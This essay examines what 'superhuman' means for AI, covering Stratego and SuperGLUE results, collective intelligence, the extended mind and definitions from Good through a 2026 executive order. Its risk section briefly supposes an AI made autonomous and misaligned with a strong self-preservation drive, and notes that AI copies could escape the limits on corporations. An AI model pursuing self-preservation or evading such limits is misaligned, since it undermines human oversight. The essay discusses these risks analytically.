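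In this usage, "superhuman" is close to being a statistical term. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) claim the first superhuman result in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Their program, Ataraxos, won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 of its twenty games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. If the two were evenly matched, the program's chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 games that weren't draws would be 17 in 65,536, or about 1 in 3,900. This calculation treats the games as independent, which they weren't, because Niemeijer could study the program's play and adjust. It also doesn't measure what Ataraxos experiences, if anything.

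People who use the word this way also don't assume that the machine resembles us. Matteo Wong of *The Atlantic* wrote in March 2026 that AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo developed "not only superhuman ability but also inhuman style", in a sentence quoted in Merriam-Webster's *Definition of superhuman*. That would be nearly contradictory if "superhuman" could only mean "human, but more so". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) puts "superhuman" in the name of its proposed goal for AI, even though it argues that there is no reason to expect the most capable systems to be good at the same things as people.

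So there are two claims to keep apart:

- **Being superhuman** means having what people have, experience and moral understanding included, and more.
- **Superhuman performance** means scoring above a stated human baseline, over a stated range of tasks.

Performing at a superhuman level and being superhuman in Vallor's sense don't imply each other. Ataraxos plays Stratego at a superhuman level without being superhuman in her sense, and Superman, who is, might well lose to Niemeijer at the game. The inequality at the start of this report tests only performance, and no choice of range, baseline or margin makes it a test of whether a system is conscious.

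Vallor herself draws much the same distinction. She says she was trying to get Bengio to acknowledge the difference between superhuman speed or accuracy and being superhuman. The game researchers' usage therefore doesn't refute her. If she is right about experience, steps 1 to 4 show that no present tool is a superhuman *being*, but they don't show that it is a mistake to call a program's play superhuman, or to use "superhuman AI" as shorthand for a program that plays that way.

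Her better complaint is that the shorthand leaves unclear which claim the speaker is making. Bengio clearly means performance. He writes in his FAQ that we could build "superhuman AI oracles" with no goals and no self, which would make no sense if "superhuman" implied a self. But an audience may not have read the FAQ, and some accounts encourage the other reading. *AI as IA* (2025) observes that people typically explain superintelligence as more of the same general intelligence that humans have.

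A big practical advantage of the performance claim is that other people can check it. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) did so for SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests on which the top systems of the time had beaten the human score in six. They found the comparison unfair. On one test, the human score came from only about 3 percent of the questions the machines had answered, and on another, the people earned $3.60 an hour, which may not have been enough to get their best work. Nobody can check a claim about a machine's inner life in this way. If "superhuman" could only have Vallor's meaning, people would have to settle her dispute with Hinton before they could call any machine superhuman.

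### The charge that the word devalues people

Vallor's main concern is how the word "superhuman" changes our idea of ourselves. If a thing with no feelings can be more than human, then feelings were never an important part of being human, and only output is left. She connects this to the industrial age, when factory owners had an interest in seeing workers as slow, replaceable machines. Labor and human rights movements spent a few hundred years insisting on dignity and justice instead. Lee's (2025) review of her book, *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, credits her with moving the debate from whether machines are agents to how people form themselves.

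She blames OpenAI in particular. For decades, she says, AGI meant a machine equivalent to a human mind, until OpenAI's charter redefined it as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". But two of the older definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) are already about work. In 1997 the physicist Mark Gubrud wrote that what mattered was whether such systems could replace human brains in jobs like running a factory or piloting an airplane. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson held that human-level AI would mean automating "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". If measuring minds by paid work is degrading, AI researchers were doing it well before OpenAI was founded in 2015.

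Vallor's evidence that the word "superhuman" lowers people's opinion of humans comes from her own talks. When she says that a chatbot only generates likely strings of words, someone usually answers that humans do the same. This shows that some people hold a bleak view of the mind, but they could have got it from a psychology course or from using the chatbot, and dropping "superhuman" would not obviously change it. Her own examples also count against the claim. She cites the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who noticed that home cooking gained prestige after the microwave arrived and that people kept running outdoors despite the treadmill. People may also keep valuing human skill at games. Sokota and colleagues report that people attending the 2025 Stratego World Championship, an event held to find the best human player, lost 38 of 40 demonstration games against Ataraxos.

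The label can also do harm in a more ordinary way, by misleading people about how well a system performs. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), on the use of language models in emergencies, lists "AI has superhuman intelligence" among common misconceptions. Someone trying to help speakers of another language may turn to a translation system that seems superhuman, assuming that something is better than nothing, when the system handles that language badly. Testing the system in that language would protect against this mistake, but Vallor's distinction would not.

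### Risk, jobs and who decides

Warnings about dangerous AI need only the claim about performance. Bengio's FAQ sets out his own reasoning as a product of probabilities:

> risk ≈ P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

*A* means that within ten years we will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. *B* means that someone then tells it to do something catastrophic, and *C* means that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself. *D* means that existing defenses save us anyway. The term in square brackets is the chance of *B* or *C* or both, if the two are independent. With illustrative values of 50, 10, 20 and 80 percent, the risk is 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.2, or just under 3 percent.

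If we learned for certain that the machine feels nothing, it is hard to see which of the four numbers would have to change. *C* might change if having goals required having feelings, but Bengio points out that AI systems trained by reward already have goals in the relevant sense. He also notes that a virus, which has no feelings, could wipe us out. If anything, a very capable system seems more dangerous without moral understanding than with it.

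Vallor agrees with Bengio that putting powerful, unreliable AI into infrastructure and weapons is dangerous, and that governing it is urgent. She says only that nobody needs the word "superhuman" to make the case. She is right, because a regulator can write a rule about systems that find software flaws or design pathogens better than a specified group of experts without using the word.

A machine needs even less to cause job losses. Vallor told Nautilus that a machine that can take your job may be "as mindless as a toaster", so long as it does the work. It doesn't have to do the work better than you either, because an employer may accept a machine that is somewhat worse but much cheaper.

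The difference between being superhuman and performing at a superhuman level matters most when people propose letting machines take over decisions because the machines are better than us. Hinton has said it is conceivable that humanity is "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", and Vallor has met people in the industry who would welcome the end of human decision-making. Their view would at least be worth discussing if the machines were wiser and kinder than we are, but a higher score is a much weaker reason to step aside. A leader in AGI research once told Vallor she was probably just bad at math after she said that justice has no mathematical solution, because people's values and interests conflict and cannot all be put on a single scale.

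## The view that societies with tools are already superhuman

In the tests of hand axes, adding machines and abacuses, the tool and its user together beat the unaided human. Some writers therefore apply the word "superhuman" to a machine's users rather than to the machine. They usually mean groups, because hardly anyone works only with tools they made themselves. The clerk at the Burroughs machine depended on the engineers who designed it, the factory that built it and whoever taught the clerk arithmetic.

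E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told an audience at Harvard on 19 November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies, religions and cultures can all do things that no individual can, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. He thinks a group's abilities depend heavily on what its members know about each other and about the whole. Under Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War, line workers received selected information about the wider production process and their place in it, which made them better at improving their own steps. Nobody could teach every worker everything about a car, so someone had to choose the facts they thought mattered most. Weyl also cites "The Emperor's New Clothes", in which everyone in the crowd can see that the emperor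 is naked, but they don't know that the others see it too until a child laughs.

Weyl wants engineers to treat AI as another means of extending human relationships. He thinks that engineers who treat it as something separate from people build dangerous systems, because no human feedback keeps them in balance, and useless ones, because they don't fit into the way people work. His advice could be good even if no corporation is superintelligent.

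Others said similar things earlier. MacIver (2018), in *How to build a superintelligence*, complains that people have been able to build superintelligences for about 100,000 years, simply by forming groups, and yet seldom put much thought into designing them. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* makes the claim in its title. (The "singularity" is a hypothetical moment when machines begin improving themselves beyond human prediction or control.)

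The statistician Cosma Shalizi gave a darker version of this view in 2010, when he wrote that the singularity was the Industrial Revolution. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* builds on his essay. Shalizi describes markets and bureaucracies as vast, inhuman systems for processing information, but he says they are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". Weyl can call them intelligent because he puts less weight on whether a system completes tasks as a human would than on whether it monitors its own functioning and responds to information by some internal logic. A badly run ministry could meet that standard, so whether a group is superintelligent has to depend on what it can do.

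### What groups do better

A group can outperform an individual just by having more people. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey of research on groups, gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one. A hospital is a better example because it treats more kinds of illness than any one of its staff could.

Psychologists have tested smaller groups for about a century, and the groups did better than individuals in most of the studies that AI Impacts lists. In 1924 Gordon found that the average of many people's guesses at an object's weight was more accurate than individual guesses, and that larger groups did better than smaller ones. If the errors are random and independent, the average of a hundred guesses is typically off by a tenth as much as a single guess. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that everyone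 shares. In 1932 Shaw found that groups of four solved more logic and word puzzles than individuals did, partly, it seems, because members caught each other's mistakes.

In small groups, adding people did not always improve performance. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. In a 1952 study of the game twenty questions, Taylor and Faust found that groups of four did no better than pairs.

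Beating the average individual also doesn't show that a group can solve anything its best member couldn't. Suppose one person in four can solve a puzzle alone. A random group of four will include at least one solver 68 percent of the time (1 − 0.75⁴). If the group does no more than recognize a right answer when a member finds it, it will still succeed nearly three times as often as the average individual.

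A 2010 study by Woolley and colleagues is more encouraging for MacIver, who wants people to design groups deliberately. It tested small groups on tasks such as puzzles, negotiations and games of checkers. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, and their overall performance depended more on how well the members coordinated than on their average or highest intelligence.

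### A threshold tied to the present

Nick Bostrom anticipated part of Weyl's claim. In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he writes that humanity's collective intelligence has grown by very large factors and could now count as "approaching superintelligence relative to a Pleistocene baseline". (The Pleistocene ended about 11,700 years ago.) He therefore defines the threshold for collective superintelligence relative to the early twenty-first century. A system qualifies only if it vastly outperforms every present-day group, and every other thinking system, across many very general domains. No present-day group can qualify, because it would have to vastly outperform itself.

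Members of an online reading group on the book disagreed about whether this baseline is sensible or a convenient way to exclude Walmart. One found it strange that the threshold should be relative and move over time. She argued that if something special happens when AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, we should expect something similar when an organization reaches that level, regardless of the date.

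Another member replied that Bostrom is mainly interested in something outside humanity that could outperform all of humanity and that no rival could catch up with. Walmart and South Korea are more powerful than any living person, but neither is likely to pull permanently ahead of its competitors. The relevant comparison is with the people alive when the machine is running, so a machine built in 2100 that outperformed the humanity of 2014, but not that of 2100, would not be the danger Bostrom had in mind.

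The reply seems right about conflict, since a general planning for war compares his army with the one it might have to fight, not with Julius Caesar's. But on this reasoning the baseline has to keep moving, so "early twenty-first century" can only be shorthand for "now". The first objection still applies to anything that depends on an absolute level of ability. For instance, whether a machine can redesign itself depends on how hard that is and how capable the machine is, not on how capable humans are at the time.

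### Long after the brain

Narayanan and Kapoor trace human power to knowledge and tools, because the brain has not improved much since the late Pleistocene. David Chapman, a former AI researcher, argues in *Better without AI* that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that gave them much power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and he attributes this to cultural evolution, in which people keep and pass on what works, rather than to any rise in innate intelligence. He is responding to people who fear superintelligence, who often argue that we are more powerful than chimpanzees because we are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than us would be more powerful still.

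This is too strong if taken literally, since chimpanzees do nothing comparable to butchering an animal with a hand axe. But Chapman is right that most of the power came late.

But we should also expect a long delay if intelligence mattered all along and its products built up slowly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a people's stock of know-how doubles every 10,000 years. After 300,000 years it has grown about a billionfold, and half of that growth came in the last 10,000 years. A visitor who arrived after the first 100,000 years would have found only a millionth of the final stock and might well have seen little difference between these people and the apes. So we can't tell from the late arrival of human power whether intelligence was driving the growth.

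Chapman's comparison counts against the idea that a brilliant mind is powerful by itself, since physicists stranded in the Pleistocene would spend most of their time looking for food. But AI systems start with much of what humanity took thousands of years to work out because, as Programmable Mutter emphasizes, language models are trained on enormous collections of human writing.

### Otto's notebook

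Weyl credits human achievements to groups. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers instead broadened what counts as part of the individual. In *The extended mind* (1998), they argued that some of the things we use to think with are literally parts of our minds. A footnote explains that their names are listed in order of how strongly they believed the central thesis.

Clark and Chalmers's first example is from the video game Tetris, where falling shapes have to fit into gaps below. Turning a shape through 90 degrees in your head takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to choose the button, and players often press it just to see whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant could turn the shape equally fast, most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers ask why the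 button should be different because it is outside the skull. Their rule is that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head counts as thinking wherever it happens.

The better-known example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what a stored memory does for her. If he had written "51st Street", he would have gone to the wrong place, even if nothing inside his head were different.

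They don't claim that every tool belongs to its user's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because of how he uses it:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He trusts what it says automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past. (Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this one is necessary.)

They thought the internet would probably fail on several counts for most people, but a file on your own computer might pass. Other people can qualify too, such as a partner who reliably remembers things for you or a waiter who knows what you like to eat.

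The main objection is that a tool can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, by Adams and Aizawa, opens with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They call inferring that something is part of a mind from its being coupled to one the coupling-constitution fallacy. Nerves make muscles contract, but a nerve is not part of the muscle. In Adams and Aizawa's view, whether a process is mental depends on the process itself, which must involve representations that have meaning in their own right. "53rd Street" in Otto's notebook has meaning only because English speakers have agreed on how to use those marks.

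Piredda's *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017) defends the extended mind against this criticism. Adams and Maher's *Cognitive Spread* (not the Adams of Adams and Aizawa) denies that the main argument for it commits the fallacy. They seem to be right about Otto. Clark and Chalmers infer that the notebook is part of his mind from the job it does, not just from the fact that he always has it with him. A rock he carried everywhere would not do that job. The question of meaning is harder to settle, and Adams and Aizawa concede that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process mental.

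One of their supporting arguments is now weaker. They held that brains could handle language, recognize faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while electronic devices could not, because brains process information differently. Machines now do all three. They may still do so in a very different way from the brain, but these examples are no longer good evidence of that.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, no actual adult is the "unaided human" in the argument from tools. Taking away Otto's notebook would be like removing part of Inga's brain, and most adults rely on something similar, such as a diary or a spouse. Clark and Chalmers call what remains without such aids the "Naked Mind", the resources a person can bring to any task regardless of surroundings. They agree that it is worth studying but think it is only part of the mind.

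Even if Adams and Aizawa are right, a weaker version of the point holds. An adult without physical tools still has a language, a number system and many methods that other people invented. Someone who multiplies mentally is using place value, the learned convention that makes the 5 in 50 worth ten times the 5 in 15. Clark and Chalmers suggest that language, which lets people spread their thinking beyond their own heads, may explain as much of the burst of human achievement in recent evolutionary time as any change inside those heads. That explanation would fit Chapman's chronology.

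Comparison with unaided people is still possible, and a mental arithmetic contest can still forbid pencils. But it measures people in an unusual condition. Testing a violinist without a violin may give interesting results, but it won't tell you much about how well the violinist plays.

### Whether corporations are superintelligent

Critics of Weyl's view have mostly concentrated on corporations, because people so often compare them with dangerous AI. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang wrote in a BuzzFeed essay that the superintelligent machines Silicon Valley fears sound a lot like capitalism, which pursues its goal relentlessly and ignores everything else people value. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepts the comparison, saying that Facebook is made up of people who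 know that time with friends offline is valuable but has no incentive to act on that knowledge. But he denies that the comparison makes fears of AI absurd. He argues that stars resemble fusion power plants in many ways, yet nobody concludes that there will never be a fusion power plant. Some of his readers objected that Chiang was warning about capitalism and wasn't trying to prove anything about AI.

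Alexander leaves open whether a corporation is more intelligent than a person. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* argues that organizations are intelligent because they have preferences and a great deal of power to satisfy them. It also reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher on AI risk, that organizations are less versatile than people. The objection as stated is weak, because a company can hire a composer, a chemist and a diplomat and then do what all three can do, although its symphonies will probably be no better than its composer's.

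Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, develops this second point in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He thinks a corporation far exceeds any individual at work that many people can do side by side. Boeing designs a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. On other work it is roughly as good as its best member. A company the size of Microsoft, told to win at Go in 2010, could have found its strongest player and put everyone else to work advising, and would still have lost to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of thousands who voted on their moves, and he won. (He was apparently reading the team's discussion forum during the game, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.)

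Some work consists of one long chain, in which nobody can start a step until the previous one is finished. The effect of adding people is then easy to calculate, if we ignore the time they spend talking to each other:

> days needed = days of work that must be done in order + (days of other work ÷ number of people)

If a project has 1,000 days of work, of which 100 have to be done in order and the rest can be divided, one person needs 1,000 days and ten people need 190. A thousand people need just under 101, and no number of people can finish in fewer than 100. A single worker ten times as fast would take 100 days, and one a thousand times as fast would take one. Computer engineers call the limit on adding workers Amdahl's law. It explains why Yudkowsky says that corporations have no basic speed advantage over their own employees, and why *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast enough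 mind could do anything a comparable group can.

Organizations can even be slower than their members. In the same guide's example, someone steals chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can step in at once, but no faster than anyone else could. Any extra intelligence the company contributed went into its procedures and incentives, which may have taken months or years to develop.

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* contrasts designing a smartphone, where one team can work on the camera while another works on the battery, with inventing general relativity, which doesn't divide well. Ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed where Einstein succeeded. Nobody has run that experiment, and Einstein had help with the geometry from his friend Marcel Grossmann. The example also assumes *average* physicists, but a whole society includes its Einsteins. On a problem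 that needs one exceptional mind, a society should do about as well as its best member, provided the others recognize the answer and use it.

Adding scientists may often fail to produce more major advances. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one participant, working from four lists of major advances, estimated that the number of advances per scientist fell a thousandfold or more between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose about as much. He concluded that extra scientists now add almost nothing because the scientific community can't absorb what they produce. A physicist who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, argued instead that the work had become harder. Many people could do the first graphene experiments, but within a few years a publishable result required stacking sheets of different materials, wiring them up and destroying the surface underneath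 without damaging anything else. If the remaining problems are so much harder, constant output from a thousand times as many people may be a considerable achievement. The physicist also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. Both explanations fit the counts, which depend on someone's judgment of what was a major advance.

Yudkowsky lists other limits on corporations. An employee can often see a better strategy than the one the company is following. The company can't improve the basic workings of its members' brains, and it has to operate among equally capable governments and competitors. He adds that its directors are people, who would mostly refuse to do something that killed everyone, including themselves. An AI system could escape several of these limits if it ran faster than people and could make copies of itself that cooperated perfectly.

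Weyl is right that groups can do things no individual can, but mostly when the work can be divided among their members. Tools can remove that restriction. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. After that, any company with a copy could do what Yudkowsky's imaginary Microsoft could not, even though the company's employees had not become better at Go. We can still say that the company, or the society, plays superhuman Go, but only because the program does. If "society" always includes its machines, no AI can ever exceed society, because whatever the AI achieves also counts as society's achievement, even if the people in it have stopped contributing anything.

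## The view that superhuman AI is a sound concept

No AI can exceed society if "society" always includes its machines, and almost every tool is superhuman if beating people at one task is enough. Defenders of the concept think they can solve both problems by specifying what the machine must beat people at and by how much. They can then agree that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and still mean something quite different by a machine that is superhuman in general.

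### From Good to Bostrom

Most later definitions derive from one by the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). In the inequality, *R* is every intellectual activity, *P* is the cleverest person at each one, and *m* is whatever "far" means. Good did not specify *E*, the person's equipment.

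To pass this test, a machine would have to beat the best lawyer at law, the best composer at composing, and the best person at every other intellectual activity. A hand axe fails because butchery isn't an intellectual activity, and even if it were, it would be only one of them. A calculator fails because arithmetic is only one intellectual activity. Every person who has ever lived fails too, since even the best lawyer is probably not a great composer.

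Bostrom has defined superintelligence at least twice. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a three-page essay, defines it as a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". His 2014 book of the same title defines it as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" lets a machine qualify even if people still beat it at a few things. Replacing "the best human brains" with "humans" makes the baseline vaguer, but if the machine is far enough ahead, it won't matter much whether it is compared with a champion or an average adult.

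Bostrom also accepts most of the argument from tools. In another passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he writes that many machines and animals already perform "at superhuman levels in narrow domains", giving bats with their sonar, calculators and chess programs as examples. He reserves the term "superintelligence" for superhuman performance across a wide range of domains.

Bostrom gives a reason for drawing the range where he does, though a critic can still complain that he drew it to keep calculators out, much as some readers suspected him of choosing the baseline for collective superintelligence to keep Walmart out. He thinks the deeper problems arise only with machines general enough to substitute for people across the board. An office that buys calculators still needs clerks, but it may not need them if it buys a machine that can do everything they do. The line therefore isn't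 arbitrary, even if nobody can say exactly where it runs.

How a definition combines domains matters as much as how many it includes. Suppose it covers a hundred domains, one of which is multiplication. A PC from 2002 multiplies five billion times as fast as the best human mental calculator. If it runs no other software, it scores zero in the other ninety-nine domains, but its average lead over people is still fifty million to one. A definition based on averages would rank it as the greatest intellect in history. Good and Bostrom instead count the domains in which a machine outperforms people. By their rule, the PC passes one test in a hundred, and making it a thousand times faster wouldn't change that.

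Good's requirement that the machine "far" surpass people is harder to defend than his requirement that it do so at every intellectual activity. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so no machine can far surpass one. On an exam where people average 96 percent, a perfect score is only about 4 percent higher. If "far" means twice the score, no machine can far surpass people on any task where they get more than half the marks. Read literally, Good's definition therefore describes a machine that cannot exist. We can repair it by counting errors or hours instead of marks, since a machine could make a tenth of the mistakes or finish in a thousandth of the time. Or we can use Bostrom's "virtually all" and leave out the tasks that people have already mastered.

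Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that in many important tasks, AI could do little better than the best people. They think trained teams of people already forecast elections about as well as possible, because the remaining error is due to chance. The AI Futures Project replies that someone looking for the limit would have pointed to professional pundits in 1980, to individual "superforecasters" (unusually accurate amateurs identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock) in 2010, and to teams of superforecasters in 2020. That is a good reason to doubt any claim that the current record is exactly the limit. It doesn't show that much improvement is still possible, and the project concedes that in forecasting it may not be.

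### Machines larger than people

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a parody published on 1 April, gives seven arguments that no machine will ever be larger than a human. Each is a well-known objection to superhuman AI with "size" written in place of "intelligence". One is that nobody fully understands how an embryo grows into an adult, so nobody could build anything bigger than an adult. Another appeals to quantum mechanics and Gödel's incompleteness theorem but omits the remaining details as too technical. Four of the seven bear on whether "superhuman" means anything.

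According to the parody, "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, volume, weight or perhaps the logarithm of girth times the square of height. Any machine will be larger than people by some measures and smaller by others. Kevin Kelly made the same argument about intelligence in earnest that year, as Narayanan and Kapoor did later. According to a footnote in the parody, lamp posts do exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". The lamp post corresponds to the hand axe in the argument from tools. It is taller than any person, but people don't conclude from this that "bigger than a person" is meaningless.

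Garfinkel and colleagues also parody the idea that human minds are already universal, arguing that people are *universally* large because they can stand on chairs, climb on each other's shoulders or put on thick sweaters. The physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", and the super-equipped argument relied on a similar idea, that any expert can explain anything to a patient learner. The parody works by confusing what people could become with what they are. Human towers have reached 12 meters and the tail of a jumbo jet stands about 19 meters high, so we can tell which is bigger without working out how tall a tower might be in principle. The serious claim has better support than the parody suggests, since size has no equivalent of a computer that can run any program, but it ignores the limits on people's time and memory.

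Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help. Even if that is true, AI could still be more intelligent than people without its help, just as a truck is larger than its driver even though the two together are larger than the truck. Their claim is itself doubtful, since intelligence doesn't always add up as size does. For example, a person who overrules a better chess program makes the team weaker.

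The last joke is the "hard problem of largeness". A machine might become physically large, but it would not be "larger than life" or "living large", so it would never *truly* be large. This parodies the hard problem of consciousness, David Chalmers's name for the puzzle of why brain activity comes with any experience at all. Vallor's objection has the same structure. I think this is the weakest of the four jokes because it depends on a pun. Nobody believes that living large has anything to do with being large, but many people believe that experience has something to do with intelligence, and Vallor gives reasons for it. The joke does show that a machine's lack of experience is no evidence that it lacks intelligence.

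An obvious reply to the parody is that size has agreed measures. Two people with a tape measure and scales will get the same figures for a jet, but no comparable instrument exists for wit. If the critics' complaint is that abilities can't be measured, the parody relies on an assumption they reject, because it replaces ability with size, which can be measured.

How much this matters depends on which argument the critic is making. Some critics argue that comparisons of intelligence are meaningless because its many measures disagree. Measures of size also disagree, yet comparisons of size are meaningful, so the reasoning is bad whatever its subject. The parody shows this without assuming anything about minds. Other critics add that nobody has a measure for most abilities. The example of size doesn't answer that objection, so defenders have to measure abilities one by one, which they can do fairly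 well for Go or translation and rather badly for leadership.

Size also has few measures, so a machine can easily exceed people on all of them. Suppose a machine has a 90 percent chance of beating people on any one measure, independently of the rest. With four measures, it wins on all of them about two times in three. With a hundred, it does so about once in 38,000. If it may lose on up to ten of the hundred, its chances rise to 58 percent, so Bostrom's "virtually" makes the standard much easier to meet. Real abilities tend to be correlated, which makes winning on every measure more likely than in this example. The parody therefore shows that "superhuman in general" makes sense, but a jumbo jet is not evidence that anyone can build a generally superhuman AI.

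### Mozart and the tree shrew

Scott Alexander, who defended the comparison between corporations and AI, belongs to the AI Futures Project. In its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the project calls the parody its favorite response to them and adds some awkward cases. It asks whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, and whether a hot air balloon has negative size if size is weight. The project argues that such puzzles matter only at the edges, and that everyone should go on saying that a jumbo jet is larger than a human. Likewise, it says there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew.

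Some invented scores show why extreme cases are easier to compare. Suppose Mozart scores 95 for music and 20 for physics, and Einstein, who played the violin, scores 40 and 95. Mozart comes out ahead only if music counts for more than about 58 percent of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that for any formula for an overall score, another that is about equally plausible will give a very different result.

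The tree shrew gets 0 for music and physics and 90 for its sense of smell, where Mozart gets 5. If music and physics count equally, the shrew outscores Mozart only when smell makes up more than 40 percent of intelligence. The choice of formula still matters, but only a strange one ranks the shrew higher. This is a good reason for putting "greatly" into the definition, because people will argue about the weights if a machine is slightly ahead in most things, but not if it is far ahead in nearly everything.

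The AI Futures Project imagines a world that has only ever contained tree shrews, but where Mozart will arrive in a few years. Anyone describing what was coming would need a word for it, and "more intelligent" would be the natural choice. This is a sound argument for having the word, but it doesn't show that anything like Mozart is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the argument and still dispute forecasts of when such an AI will arrive.

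### Five cases

Other writers set the baseline higher than one person. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) objects that "human level" is no standard, because people differ enormously at any given kind of mental work. He therefore uses separate terms for different levels of ability. "Full" AGI does roughly all human intellectual tasks at least as well as top experts, which he stresses no human has ever done. He compares it to one person who combines the abilities of the ten most capable people you know of, speaks a hundred languages and works for less than the minimum wage. Superintelligence must outperform "collective human expertise". At minimum, he pictures it as a large number of full AGIs working together at a hundred times human speed.

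In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre helped to found, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" could mean each human separately, which is close to Good's test, or all humans together, which is close to Aguirre's. A machine that outdid every living scientist but not the whole scientific community could qualify only under the first reading. This ambiguity is probably acceptable in a campaign, but a law would need to specify which reading applies.

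The table applies these definitions, the loosest reading of "superhuman" and the one that the US government adopted in September 2026.

| Definition | Hand axe | Calculator | Chess engine | Modern state | Frontier model, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats an unaided person at something | yes, in someone's hand | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Good, 1965: far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity | no | no | no | no | no |
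| Bostrom, 2014: greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest | no | no | no | disputed | no |
| Aguirre: far surpasses people in all domains and outperforms their collective expertise | no | no | no | no | no |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025: significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | no | no | no | no | no |
| US executive order, 2026: makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives | no | probably not | yes | no | yes |

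In the first three columns, the definitions from Good, Bostrom, Aguirre and the institute all exclude the axe, the calculator and the chess engine, as defenders of the concept would hope. The definitions would exclude them even if no one had objected that every tool exceeds unaided human ability.

The modern state is the difficult case. Good's definition excludes it because it isn't a machine, and it would fail anyway because it can't write better symphonies than its best composer. Bostrom's 2014 wording is less clear, because it covers any "intellect". Weyl would presumably say that a state qualifies, while Yudkowsky would say that it doesn't, because too many kinds of thinking can't be divided among its citizens. Aguirre's definition excludes it too, because a state consists of collective human expertise and can't outperform that expertise.

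### One name for everything

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the new term has the same meaning in federal law as the old one. Both refer to a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in pursuit of objectives that people have set (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

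This definition sets no range, margin or baseline, so a system can meet it without outperforming anyone. A chess program that loses to every child it plays counts as Super Intelligence because it decides on moves, and so does an email filter that misfiles half of all messages.

MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump's own reason for the change is that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The order itself gives a more ambitious reason. As quoted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, it says that today's leading systems amplify human ingenuity and enable Americans "to achieve what was previously impossible". That may well be true, but the hand axe, the printing press and the telescope also enabled people to do what was previously impossible. The order's reason for using the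 word "super" therefore applies to those tools too, which returns us to the argument from tools.

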